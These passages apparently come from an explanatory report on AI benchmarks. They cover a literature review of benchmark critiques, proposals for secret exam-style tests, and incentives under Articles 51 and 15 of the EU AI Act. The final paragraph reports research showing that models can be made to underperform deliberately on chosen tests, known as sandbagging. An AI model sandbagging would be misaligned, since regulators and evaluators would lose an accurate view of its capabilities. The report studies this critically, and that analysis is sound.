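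Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications criticising benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started with the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed citations in both directions and kept only work that was mainly critical. The review is therefore a good guide to the kinds of problem benchmarks have, including poor documentation, leaked test data and commercial pressure, but not to how common they are.

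Some critics want to run AI tests more like school exams. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose secret questions, a sealed testing environment and regular replacement of old questions. They also offer their own platform for running such tests. Secrecy would make it harder to train models on the test questions. However, replacing questions goes against Hendrycks's advice to leave a benchmark unchanged, and regulators would need a reliable way to compare scores from different years.

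Under Article 51 of the Act, benchmarks can be used to decide whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", a finding that brings extra legal duties. A company may therefore want a low score on a capability test, even if it wants a high score on a robustness test under Article 15. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on chosen tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Leaderboards were not designed to detect sandbagging, because everyone who entered them wanted a high score.
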